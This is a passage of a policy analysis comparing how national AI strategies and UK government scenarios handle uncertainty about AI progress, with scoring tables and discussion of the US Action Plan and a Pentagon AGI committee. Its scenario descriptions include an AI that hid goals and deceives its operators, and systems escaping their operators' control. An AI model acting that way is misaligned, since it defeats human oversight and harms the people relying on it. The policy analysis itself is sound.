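Singapore and Japan published strategies later in 2019. Singapore's government chose five national projects, including freight planning and the prediction of chronic disease, with milestones up to 2030. These are commitments to use AI rather than forecasts of what it will be able to do. The government put its more flexible work into a separate guide to responsible AI for companies, which it issued in January 2019 and revised a year later.

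Japan's strategy of June 2019 included a target of training 250,000 people a year to apply AI by 2025. The government followed up on its progress and issued new versions in 2021 and 2022. The April 2022 version gave much more attention to national emergencies, specifically earthquakes and pandemics. Frequent revision let officials respond to the pandemic they had just experienced, but did not lead them to ask whether AI might cause the next emergency.

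### Britain in 2021

The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) is the only one of the seven headline strategies in which ministers discuss AGI at any length. It opens in a very different tone, describing itself as a "ten-year plan to make Britain a global AI superpower", and its executive summary says the country is already a superpower.

A short passage headed "The longer term" is more careful. It recalls that enthusiasts since the 1950s have repeatedly promised great advances that stayed "about 20 years away". The American council had used the same history of failed forecasts to support its own forecast that AGI would not come soon, but the British strategy avoids giving a date. It says that although AGI might sound like science fiction, the government will watch the technology and "take seriously the possibility of AGI". A later chapter also takes seriously the long-term risk of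 AGI that does not share human aims, and the "unforeseeable changes" it would bring.

The UK's 2021 National AI Strategy stated three assumptions about the coming decade: progress would depend on access to people, data, computing power and finance; AI would become mainstream in much of the economy; and regulation would need to keep pace with it. The third is really a task for the government. The strategy did not explain what the government would do if one of the assumptions turned out to be false.

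Their plans for monitoring were similarly incomplete. They promised a "more precise and timely approach" to tracking AI progress, and a team within six months to look for emerging safety problems. They also promised to publish indicators to help them "course-correct" if they were falling short. However, those indicators were meant to track whether the strategy was working, and a government can meet every target in its plan while AI develops in a direction that makes the plan irrelevant.

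The regulatory chapter has the clearest sign of a policy open to revision. Since 2018, ministers had left AI to existing regulators, such as those for finance and communications. The chapter lists arguments for and against this approach, sets out three alternatives, and promises a decision in early 2022. The reason for reconsidering was that regulators had begun to overlap and contradict one another, not that AI had reached some agreed level of capability.

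### The scores

The table gives each document an uncertainty score out of 10, with up to 2 points for hedged language, up to 4 for scenario-based language and up to 4 for adaptive language.

| Document | Hedged | Scenario-based | Adaptive | Total | Passage that decided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, October 2016 report | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | AGI's arrival "ranges from 2030 to centuries from now"; named milestones |
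| United Kingdom, 2021 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | "take seriously the possibility of AGI" |
| China, 2017 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | AI's uncertain development brings new challenges; yearly evaluation and adjustment |
| European Union, 2018 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | A promise to review and update the plan every year |
| Japan, 2019 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Follow-up of progress, without a named indicator of AI's course |
| Canada, 2017 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Funding for researchers and institutes |
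| Singapore, 2019 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Five projects with milestones to 2030 |
| United States, 2019 order | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Continued leadership is "of paramount importance" |

The American and British scores are the most reliable. The others are based on each document's main goals, warnings and review clauses, so an overlooked sentence could only raise them. Several scores are debatable. The American document warned that monitoring would become harder if competition made AI companies more secretive. This scores one point as an assumption that could fail, though a generous reader would give it two. A stricter reader would not give China full marks for its evaluations, because they were designed mainly to check whether ministries were meeting their targets.

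The United States is in both the top and bottom rows. The order of the rows in between depends on how one weighs candor about the future against regular revision. Britain's strategy was more candid than China's or the EU's, but only the Chinese and European plans had a regular timetable for revision.

### Inevitable and yet open

Researchers who have studied the rhetoric of these strategies describe them as much more alike than the scores suggest. In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) compared 14 documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, including a speech by French president Emmanuel Macron. They read each one closely, grouped the recurring themes, and worked out how the themes formed a story.

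They found nearly the same story in all four countries. First, AI is coming whatever anyone does. Chinese officials wrote that it "will profoundly change human society", and Macron said the revolution "is happening today". Second, the nation must adopt AI or fall behind its competitors. A German technology strategy warned that in this phase of digitalisation "the fast beat the slow". Third, nobody can be sure what the change will bring, and there is much to hope for and to fear. Fourth, the country therefore needs leaders to steer it towards good outcomes.

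The first and last parts seem to conflict. If AI is unstoppable, it is hard to see what a president has left to decide. Bareis and Katzenbach call the turn to leadership "somewhat inconsistent" with what comes before, but they argue that it works well as persuasion. Presenting AI as inevitable makes the matter urgent and rules out doing without it. Presenting the future as open then gives politicians a role, and a reason to ask for money and support.

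The two claims can also be consistent, because they are usually about different things. Drafters treat the arrival of AI as certain, but its uses, and who gains from them, as a matter of choice. Someone in 1850 could have been sure that railways would spread and still have argued about where to lay the track. The December 2016 report says that AI will transform work, but also that "technology is not destiny". The British strategy says that AI "will become mainstream", but that today's choices will determine whether it strengthens democracies or authoritarian regimes.

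But a minister who writes that the nation can shape its future with AI is claiming some control over that future, which is different from admitting that nobody knows when or whether AGI will arrive. This difference is probably why Bareis and Katzenbach find uncertainty in all four countries while Trump's order scores 0. They count hopes and fears about what AI will bring, whereas a document scores above 0 only if its drafters identify something they do not know.

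Their choice of documents also made the strategies look more uniform. Their American texts date from 2018 to 2021, which leaves out the two 2016 reports, the strongest counterexample to the claim that strategies treat AI as a settled fact. Because the study is interpretive, it does not show how often each theme appears or whether another reader would have found the same four themes.

Bareis and Katzenbach warn that once a government has spent money on a vision and staked its reputation on it, the promise can become a requirement, and changing course becomes difficult. If so, governments can be expected to revise confident strategies more slowly. The two researchers did not test this by following the strategies over time, and they note that a new government can discard a strategy.

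Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues, in *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*, analysed the roles that 49 EU and US documents published between 2016 and 2018 assign to the state and the public. The documents tend to combine high hopes for AI with worries about problems such as inequality and the power of a few large companies. They present better governance as the way to fulfil the hopes and address the worries, with the state both promoting AI and protecting people from it. The study found that the documents rarely explain what governance means or how the public would reach agreement.

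They also describe tentative governance, in which officials treat their measures as preliminary and leave room to experiment and learn instead of setting fixed targets. The American drone rule is a good example. China's targets for 2030 are close to the opposite, although its yearly evaluations make them less rigid.

Ossewaarde and Gülenç (2020), in *National Varieties of Artificial Intelligence Discourses*, found less worry in the Western European policies they studied, which present AI as a benevolent and even heroic force that will solve national problems. The two findings may differ because different kinds of writers produced the texts. The 49 documents include work by think tanks and campaigners, some of them sharply critical of AI companies, so not all the worries in those documents came from governments.

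*Emerging technology for economic competitiveness or societal challenges?* (Ulnicane, 2022), a follow-up by one of the same researchers, also points out that the documents promise both economic growth and progress on social problems such as health and climate change, but do not address whether these goals are compatible. Promising both can let drafters hide disagreement over how to value outcomes.

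### What events have overtaken

The American council's account of the technology became outdated fastest. The council thought it infeasible to turn a narrow AI system into a general one, because each application seemed to need its own methods. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, learn translation, programming, poetry and much else with one method and often in a single model. That meets two of the council's three milestones, transfer learning and unified methods. Only the third, a housecleaning robot, still seems to be missing. The milestones were well chosen, but when the first two were met, the federal government had no agreed plan for responding.

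The warning about secrecy came true. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training details, information companies had often published about their models in 2016.

The forecast that AGI was at least decades away has not failed yet, because the 20 years in the covering letter end in 2036. But the OECD's experts now hold a range of views, so the forecast can no longer be presented as a consensus. The advice that superintelligence should barely affect policy has held up less well, because governments have met at summits about the dangers of advanced AI since 2023.

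By China's 2025 deadline, Chinese companies had released models that came close to the best American ones, so officials could reasonably say the country had met its target of a major breakthrough. But the plan never defined that term, so they could have said this in almost any case.

Britain's first assumption has held up well, because computing power and finance have become even more important to AI progress than in 2021. Its remark that AGI always seems to be 20 years away looks dated now that many forecasters expect it much sooner.

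The report on jobs gave a wide range for the share of jobs AI threatened, from 9% to 47%, but expressed much less doubt about which jobs those were. It said research "consistently finds" the threat concentrated among lower-paid and less-educated workers. This turned out to be wrong for language models, which are good at writing and programming, so the occupations most exposed to them include many that usually require a degree.

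## How does the United Kingdom use scenarios in planning for AI?

In 2021, British ministers discussed artificial general intelligence in the national AI strategy. Since then, officials have explored AI's uncertain future mostly in separate reports from the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which supports the government's chief scientific adviser and studies possible futures for other departments.

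### From the Bletchley summit to the 2026 scenarios

GO-Science published *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, which covers the most capable general-purpose models of the time, in October 2023, shortly before Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Officials also prepared a longer study for the summit, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), on how AI might develop by 2030. They consulted more than 70 experts for the two documents. GO-Science dated the longer study January 2024 but did not publish it until April 2025. By then, its account of current models, which ended with GPT-4 and Google's Bard chatbot, was 18 months old. *AI 2030 Scenarios* warns that it was written quickly, might have missed evidence, and was expected to become outdated in parts soon.

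GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published on 15 June, has almost the same title as the 2023 set but uses new evidence and scenarios. GO-Science produced it with the technology ministry and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Officials said that AI's abilities, investment in it and world politics had changed too much since 2023 for the old scenarios to remain useful.

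In one of their figures, the length of software tasks that AI could finish in half of its attempts grew from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months. Elsewhere in the same report, officials still use the older estimate of one doubling about every seven months.

### How officials built five futures

In 2023, the team started by choosing five *critical uncertainties*, factors that matter a great deal to the future of AI and are very hard to predict. These were how capable AI becomes, who controls and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. For each one, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030.

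Officials started with five uncertainties, each with two possible outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. They then compared every outcome with every other and removed combinations that contained a contradiction, a method called general morphological analysis. Each pair of outcomes that cannot occur together rules out all eight combinations that include it. Thirteen combinations remained. Experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, and the team wrote a full narrative for each. Because the experts were choosing for variety, the five scenarios do not represent what will probably happen.

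For the 2026 edition, officials kept the five uncertainties with small changes and added a sixth by separating job losses from adoption, since companies can use AI widely without dismissing people. They also scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty. These scores allow 15,625 combinations, so five scenarios can cover very few of them. GO-Science does not describe a new vote, and four of the five new scenarios are based on earlier ones.

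The marks are relative to what officials consider plausible for 2030, with 1 and 5 at the edges of that range. Even a 1 for capability means AI systems "substantially more capable than those available today".

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
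| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scenarios follow three capability trajectories. In Trajectory 1, which includes the Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios, progress slows and AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. In Slow Burn, AI shares fall sharply in 2028, organisations restrict what AI may do, and the economy gains little. In Open Frontier, conflict disrupts the supply of chips, and models that anyone can download nearly catch up with the best private ones. Cheap AI benefits both businesses and criminals, and systems that have escaped their operators' control cause service outages.

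In Trajectory 2, AI keeps improving at its current pace until it matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most decisions, unemployment holds steady, and real wages rise as they last did in the 2000s. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate the market and unemployment reaches recession levels. Only half of the workers who lose their jobs to AI find new ones, and much of the profit leaves Britain.

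In Trajectory 3, progress accelerates because AI automates AI research, and AI outperforms experts at virtually everything. This leads to the Take-Off scenario, in which the United States restricts access to the best systems and an arms race takes priority over safety. The leading system acquired hidden goals during training and deceives the people who run it.

Two scenarios share Trajectory 1 and two share Trajectory 2, so the set treats the pace of AI progress separately from the severity of its effects.

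### Why there are no likelihoods and no British policies

Officials excluded estimates of likelihood from the 2026 report. They describe the future of AI as deeply uncertain, and argue that collecting more data or calculating probabilities cannot remove this uncertainty. Assigning probabilities would also be difficult in practice, because they add up to 100% only if exactly one of the scenarios will happen. GO-Science expects the real future to combine elements of several scenarios, and perhaps to move from one to another, so the chance of a single scenario, such as Open Frontier, has no clear meaning.

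Without likelihoods, the scenarios don't help an official who can take only one precaution choose between a danger that is almost certain and one that is barely possible. GO-Science does not avoid prediction entirely. The chief scientific adviser writes in the foreword that it is "clear that AI will have a profound impact by 2030", although in the Slow Burn scenario AI has only a minimal effect on economic growth.

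British policies are missing for a different reason. The scenarios exist to test policies, so they can't already include the government's response. If British ministers successfully retrained displaced workers in one scenario, nobody could use that scenario to find out whether retraining was necessary. In the first report, GO-Science called this approach "policy off" and admitted that it was implausible for the government to do nothing until 2030.

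Foreign governments act in the scenarios, while the British government does not. In Take-Off, for example, China nationalises its AI industry. The rule also leaves out a feedback that could matter a lot. Officials note that public trust may be one of the main influences on how widely people use AI, especially if distrust leads governments to intervene, but they exclude such interventions.

### What happened to "AI Disappoints"

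At the end of the 2026 report, officials list what they changed. The most revealing change is to the lowest scenario, which was called "AI Disappoints" in the first set. In that scenario, AI had improved somewhat since the early 2020s, but more slowly than many expected, and investors were looking for the next big development. Officials replaced it with "Slow Burn", in which AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity. They explained that AI is now "unlikely to conclusively disappoint", because companies could find new uses for existing systems even if the systems stopped improving much.

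Both scenarios have a capability mark of 1, but officials had raised the level that a 1 stands for, so comparing only the marks would wrongly suggest that nothing had changed. They also raised the levels for higher marks. "AI 'Wild West'", in which many different groups ran moderately capable systems, had a capability mark of 3, while its successor, Open Frontier, has a 1.

Officials also corrected the logic of the scenarios. They raised the adoption score of the scenario about mass job losses from 3 to 5, because AI cannot replace workers at companies that don't use it. They merged two scenarios about highly advanced AI into Take-Off, which made room for Augmented Growth, a largely benign future. They had deliberately left such futures out of the first report and added this one for balance. They also made at least one slip, giving Slow Burn a 2 for access in the list of changes but a 3 in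 the scenario itself.

### Was the lowest scenario too low?

Events tested the new lowest scenario, Trajectory 1, within five months. In this scenario, AI in 2030 supports scientific work but is still "limited at producing novel insights". Officials list software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation as fields in which AI outperforms experts, and add mathematics only in Trajectory 2.

In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated, computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. That month OpenAI also released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, so multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers takes about *n*^2.25 operations. Maier explains in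 *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that decades of work had brought the exponent down to about 2.37, and that many researchers expected the answer to be 2. Finding a faster method that people had missed for decades and showing that the expected answer was wrong surely counts as novel insight.

AI passed the lowest 2030 level in mathematics in 2026 and is close to it in software. Officials say Trajectory 1 includes software tasks that would take an experienced person days. METR's November figure was already about a working week, although AI succeeds at tasks of that length only half the time.

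This suggests that officials set the bottom of the range too low. They may also have set it too high in another respect, because every scenario assumes substantial improvement after June 2026. If progress had stopped for good in November 2026, AI in 2030 would be better at mathematics than Trajectory 1 allows but less reliable than it assumes, and no scenario has that combination. Officials acknowledge that AI progress is "jagged", with great strength in some fields and persistent weakness in others, yet they put capability on a single scale on which all abilities rise and fall together. The range was therefore too narrow at the bottom and needed a second low scenario with more uneven abilities.

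The best defence of Slow Burn starts from the fact that a computer can check a mathematical proof, so developers can give a model automatic feedback on millions of attempts. GO-Science calls fields like this "verifiable domains" and includes parts of mathematics among them. Trajectory 1 already has AI outperforming experts in such fields, and it introduces its three examples with "such as", so the list is not exhaustive. Officials also warned that gains in mathematics and coding may not carry over to work that is hard to check, such as forming hypotheses or designing experiments. Both of the autumn problems had been chosen and precisely stated by people long before. The Yang–Mills proof also built on earlier human work, which OpenAI did not properly credit, according to the committee's report (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*).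 A school or hospital planner would also learn much the same from Slow Burn if its AI were brilliant at mathematics.

The defence works for that planner, but less well for officials who worry about Take-Off. GO-Science expects that AI will still need to master tasks that are hard to verify and develop original insight before it can fully automate AI research. The proofs are evidence that it is gaining original insight.

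### The Action Plan's bet

Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, wrote the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which published it in January 2025. The UK government lists it as an independent report, but Prime Minister Keir Starmer endorsed it in the government's response, warning that "this race is speeding up". The OECD describes it as the government's "central AI strategy document".

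Clifford makes 50 recommendations on matters such as data centres, public data, training and the use of AI in public services. He also writes that "no one can say with certainty" what AI will look like in ten years, and compares two futures. If progress slows, Britain will still benefit from today's AI and from better infrastructure and skills. If progress continues, foreigners may decide the future of science, technology and work in a country without a stake in advanced AI. He judges that investing too little is much riskier than investing too much, and calls this an "asymmetric bet".

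This is a respectable way to decide without probabilities. A planner can ask how far each option would fall short of the best choice in each future, then pick the option whose worst shortfall is smallest. But the quality of the choice depends on which futures the planner considers, and Clifford's two differ only in how fast AI improves. The futures in the first GO-Science report, which officials had finished a year earlier, also differed in how safe AI was and who controlled it. In some of them, rapid adoption is itself a danger. In Take-Off, for example, governments and companies hand critical systems to an AI that is deceiving them.

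GO-Science recommends testing a policy against each scenario. One of Clifford's main proposals, to expand public computing power for AI research at least 20-fold by 2030 and speed up the building of private data centres, looks fairly robust in a rough version of that test. It would help in Augmented Growth, where organisations ration AI for lack of computing power; in Transformation Economy, where planning rules and energy prices push British companies onto foreign data centres; and in Open Frontier, where chips are scarce. But in Slow Burn some of the capacity might sit idle, and in Take-Off British data centres would not give anyone access to American models. Clifford's proposal that the state should invest in AI companies looks riskier, because a market correction hits the AI industry in 2028 in both slow scenarios.

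Some of the plan's assumptions are in its footnotes, including that the need for computing power will keep growing fourfold a year. At that rate, a 20-fold expansion covers just over two years of growth. In a later chapter, Clifford expects the computing power used to train frontier models to grow about 10,000-fold in five years. Fourfold annual growth would give an increase of only about 1,000-fold over the same period, though the two figures may measure different things.

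Another footnote assumes that each pound will buy eight times as much computing by 2030. If so, 20 times today's capacity would cost only two and a half times as much as today's capacity did. If prices did not fall, it would cost 20 times as much. DSIT published these assumptions, which many governments would not have done, but the plan does not explain what ministers should do if one proves wrong.

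A year later, DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026) reported that the government had met 38 of the 50 commitments and chosen five zones for data centres, and that companies had delivered more than a million AI training courses. Starmer wrote that the government had "moved decisively from ambition to delivery". The report did not return to the asymmetric bet or consider whether a year of rapid progress in AI had changed the case for any of the 50 actions. This is understandable, because a progress report mainly has to show whether ministers kept their promises, but it means that the government did not check the plan's assumptions.

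### Did the scenarios change any decision?

The word "scenario" appears in neither the Action Plan nor the review. That is weak evidence that scenarios didn't inform the plan, since Clifford may have read the first GO-Science report without mentioning it. But it means the public record doesn't connect Britain's main study of AI futures to its main AI strategy.

GO-Science reports that departments across government have used the first set of scenarios to test policies and that the set remains in regular demand, but it does not name a policy that changed as a result. Officials from 13 departments and agencies, including the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence, contributed to workshops for the second set. The workshops may well have changed how these officials think about AI, though this would be hard to trace in any particular decision.

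The most detailed case comes from the Department of Health and Social Care, which adapted the scenarios to test its own strategies. Its team interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and others, and used their answers to refine the scenarios for health and care. The published account describes this process but does not describe any decision that resulted from it.

The health department also weakened the test by treating highly capable AI as a fixed assumption and using only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. A plan to train fewer radiologists, for example, might work in all three scenarios but fail badly in Slow Burn, and the team would not find out. GO-Science declined to say how likely each scenario was, but the health department in effect made its own estimate by leaving out the two slow ones. Leaving them out looks more reasonable after the autumn proofs than it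 did in June, but hospitals need AI to be reliable and trusted by the public as well as capable, and it could still fall short on reliability or trust.

Researchers outside government have used the scenarios too. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* compares a library of AI emergencies with the five scenarios and finds that each emergency could occur in at least two of them. However, most of the emergencies fit Take-Off better than Slow Burn, and the assessment is a preliminary one by a small team.

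On the public record, the scenarios have changed how some officials analyse AI, but there is no documented case of their changing what the government did. Convincing evidence would be a published decision that was explained by the scenarios, such as a department cutting a programme because it failed in one of them. There may be cases that outsiders cannot see, because British officials normally advise ministers in confidence.

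### The two-year horizon of the National Security Risk Assessment

Scenarios might also influence policy through the government's emergency planning, but the planning rules make this difficult. The public risk register, which treats AI as a long-term pressure rather than a possible emergency, is based on the National Security Risk Assessment. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, the assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and risks with an annual likelihood below one in 100,000.

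The likelihood floor is low, at about a one in 50,000 chance of occurring within the two years. Some forecasters put the worst AI risks far above that, and an official who accepted their figures could include those risks. But the assessment requires a likelihood estimate, and GO-Science declines to make one.

The two-year horizon excludes more scenarios. An assessment made in June 2026 looks ahead to June 2028, but AI reaches the levels described in Transformation Economy and Take-Off only from 2029. Assessments could cover these scenarios from 2027 at the earliest, leaving two years or less to prepare. That may be enough time to write an emergency plan, but probably not to train specialists or pass a law and build a regulator to enforce it.

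A short horizon has the advantage of keeping officials focused on dangers they can describe, so that speculative risks don't crowd out floods and power cuts. Including a risk in the national register also does not guarantee good preparation for it. Pandemic influenza topped the British register from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not anticipate a disease like COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread. An official review later recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios. The government has since begun to supplement the assessment with tests of its general ability to respond to emergencies.

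### Scoring the strategy and the scenarios

GO-Science's report is a foresight document and the Action Plan is a headline strategy, so the gap between their uncertainty scores shows how differently the UK government writes in each format, not which team did better work.

| Document | Hedged | Scenario-based | Adaptive | Total | Passage that decided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action Plan, January 2025 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | How and when AI will change the labour market "is unclear" |
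| Action Plan review, January 2026 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | A new unit will advise on when new employment policies are needed |
| *AI Scenarios 2030*, June 2026 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 | Five futures, with the assumptions behind them |

The Action Plan gets one point for its two brief futures, one for the assumptions in its footnotes and one for a promise to keep scanning for new AI capabilities. It has no date or trigger for revision. A stricter reader would take off a point for hedging, because the deciding passage is about jobs, not what AI will be able to do. The 2021 strategy scored 6, so the headline strategy's score has hardly changed. The review is much more confident than the plan, but its new unit on the future of work is a step towards adaptive policy. It would be a bigger step if ministers had said which employment figures would lead them to act.

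The scenario report gets full marks for everything except adaptive language. Officials recommend tracking trends in computing power and efficiency, and tell departments to work out for themselves what to measure to know which scenario is unfolding. They name no measurement that would rule out a scenario and set no date for the next edition. A department using Slow Burn in December 2026 could not tell from the report whether the autumn's proofs were a reason to switch scenarios.

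## How do the strategies of the United States and China treat what they cannot predict?

British officials keep most of their doubts about AI in a separate scenario study. American doubts are more scattered, with some in the later chapters of the main strategy and others in a defence law. China's strategy contains very few doubts, and the strongest Chinese warning about AI appeared in a Communist Party journal.

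### What the American plan takes for granted

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025, six months after President Trump revoked his predecessor's 2023 order on AI. In the introduction, three of Trump's senior advisers write that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and must win it as it won the space race. They predict that victory "will usher in a new golden age", at once an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance. They also forecast that AI will help Americans by "complementing their work—not replacing it".

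The advisers attach no conditions to these claims. A president can decide to compete with China, but whether AI complements workers or replaces them depends on what AI turns out to be capable of and how employers use it.

America's AI Action Plan never states its largest assumption, that demand for computing will keep growing. Its infrastructure chapter calls for quicker environmental permits for data centres, federal land to build them on, and measures to stop power plants from closing too early, which all make most sense if demand does grow. Unlike Matt Clifford's plan for Britain, the American plan doesn't consider slower progress. Its energy measures may be useful even if the assumption is wrong, since homes and factories could use the electricity, but a data centre permit would have little value to anyone except AI companies.

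The plan never mentions AGI and gives no year for any advance in AI, so it avoids the problem with China's 2025 deadline for undefined "major breakthroughs". But an official who has to carry out the plan can't tell whether it is meant for AI that helps office workers or for AI that outperforms them at everything.

### What the later chapters admit

Like the American report of October 2016, the document contains more doubt in its body than in its opening pages. The introduction has one sentence about watching for "emerging and unforeseen risks". Later chapters express more specific doubts about how models behave, what they can do, and how they will affect jobs.

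America's AI Action Plan says that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". Engineers know roughly how large language models work but often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, so they struggle to predict what it will do next. The plan proposes a research programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, on interpretability (working out how a model reaches its outputs), control, and resistance to deliberate attack. The stated aim is to let the military use AI more fully where lives are at stake. This passage treats unpredictable behaviour as an obstacle to adoption and does not consider whether it could be a reason to hold a model back.

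America's AI Action Plan says the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It calls for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing body in the Commerce Department, to evaluate frontier models with their developers and update its tests as necessary. The plan argues for testing American models in particular because American companies are ahead, so the dangers in their models probably preview what rival countries will soon have.

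If the argument is right, American models work as an early warning system, and the size of the American lead determines how much warning they give. At a hearing in May 2026, recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026), the Democratic senator Elissa Slotkin put China about 6 to 12 months behind. That would be enough time to patch software but hardly enough to build a vaccine factory. If Chinese developers moved ahead, or succeeded with a different kind of system, tests of American models would give no warning. The plan relies in that case on intelligence about foreign projects and on CAISI's assessments of rivals' systems. It does not specify any result that would oblige anyone to act, a gap it shares with the milestones that the American science council proposed in 2016.

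The workforce chapter includes measures that would help if the introduction's forecast about jobs proves wrong. It calls for federal statisticians to study job creation, displacement and wages, using data such as the Census Bureau's existing survey of how many firms use AI. A new research hub in the Labor Department would publish recurring analyses and "conduct scenario planning for a range of potential AI impact levels". The department would also pay for rapid retraining of people who lose their jobs to AI, "where appropriate". These are most of the parts of an adaptive policy, but the chapter sets no numerical threshold, such as a rate of displacement, at which retraining money would become available.

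America's AI Action Plan also calls for agencies to add AI to their existing procedures for responding to cyber incidents. This measure is fairly robust because a response team with the right experts on call is useful whichever system fails and however fast AI improves.

### The legislative recommendations of March 2026

In March 2026 the White House followed the plan with proposals for new laws in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, contrasts the plan, a high-level strategy, with the framework, which calls on Congress to legislate. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the framework itself creates no legal duties.

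One recommendation deals directly with uncertainty. The administration asks Congress to ensure that national security agencies have enough technical capacity to understand what frontier models can do, and that they plan for any "potential concerns", partly by consulting the developers. An adaptive policy needs officials who can interpret the measurements it depends on. But this passage does not specify what the agencies should measure, and it is vaguer than the plan, which at least named cyberattacks and biological weapons.

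The framework may also affect how the country learns about AI. The National Governors Association's *In Summary* traces it to an executive order of December 2025, in which Trump asked for a uniform national approach because differing state laws could raise costs and slow innovation. The earlier Action Plan was milder. It called for withholding federal money from states with burdensome AI rules, but also for not interfering with "prudent" ones.

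When nobody knows which rules will work, a patchwork of state laws has some value, since each law is a trial that other states can copy or avoid. This argument is stronger for local uses of AI, such as hiring or school tests, than for frontier models. A developer is unlikely to train separate models for California and Texas, so a strict law in one large state could change the models available in every state, leaving no unaffected states for comparison.

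### Section 1535 and the Pentagon's committee

Congress has been much more explicit than the White House about AGI. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) requires the defence secretary to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The section is part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law, which took effect in December 2025. Many of the act's AI provisions deal with current systems, as the national security publication Lawfare notes, but this one concerns future AI.

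The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. The law also names the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau, four under secretaries, and the Pentagon's chief AI officer. It does not reserve a seat for CAISI, which tests frontier models for the government.

Congress gave the committee six tasks:

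- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that "approach or achieve" AGI;
- analyse where AI models, chips and related technologies are heading, over several time horizons;
- assess how adversaries might develop and use AI, including any pursuit of AGI;
- study how advanced AI would affect military networks and the commanders who rely on them;
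- draw up a strategy for adoption and oversight, with guardrails, ways for people to override AI, resource needs and measurable goals;
- analyse the threat from adversaries' advanced AI and develop ways to counter it.

The committee must meet at least once every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The Pentagon has to publish the report, apart from any classified annex. The committee's mandate expires at the end of 2027.

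This is a rare case of a government legally requiring people to consider AI that does not exist yet, but the wording has two weaknesses. Congress defined "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI, so the members must first agree on what counts as AGI. The law also refers to a single "forecasted trajectory" for AI models but to multiple "possible" trajectories for adversaries. A committee that took this literally could produce one forecast of the technology and several of China, although nothing in the law forbids it from considering several of each.

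Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026) reproduces a letter that Banks, a Republican, sent to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in March. "We do not know if this progress will occur rapidly or slowly," Banks wrote of AI, and he advised the Pentagon to prepare for a variety of possibilities. He asked whether AI could speed up AI research so much that one country gained a lasting lead, and he suggested tracking power, cooling, chip shipments and building layouts to detect secret AI projects. The Action Plan names no indicators this concrete for the pace of AI progress.

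It is much less clear what the committee has done. *The NDAA*, a commentary by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) for the Institute for Law & AI, reported no public sign by 30 June that the Pentagon had set up the committee or that the committee had met. The law does not require the Pentagon to announce either, so the lack of an announcement proves little. There seems to be no later public account. Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own. Depending on when it started, it may meet only three or four times before it reports, and Basumallik and colleagues worry that its busy members will send subordinates. METR's figures imply that, at the latest pace of progress, the length of software tasks AI can finish nearly doubles between quarterly meetings.

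Section 1533 of the same law shows how easily the Pentagon could adopt AI systems before evaluating them. It gives a Pentagon team until June 2027 to develop a common way of assessing AI models, and until January 2028 to assess the major systems already in use. Between the law's passage and that last deadline, task length will grow about elevenfold if it keeps doubling every seven months, and more than a hundredfold if it doubles every 3.6 months. Systems that have fewer than 500 users a year or are used only for research do not count as major, so the most advanced models might not be assessed at all. Meanwhile, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 120 days to revise its buying procedures so that it could adopt the most advanced models quickly.

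### A new name and a new task force

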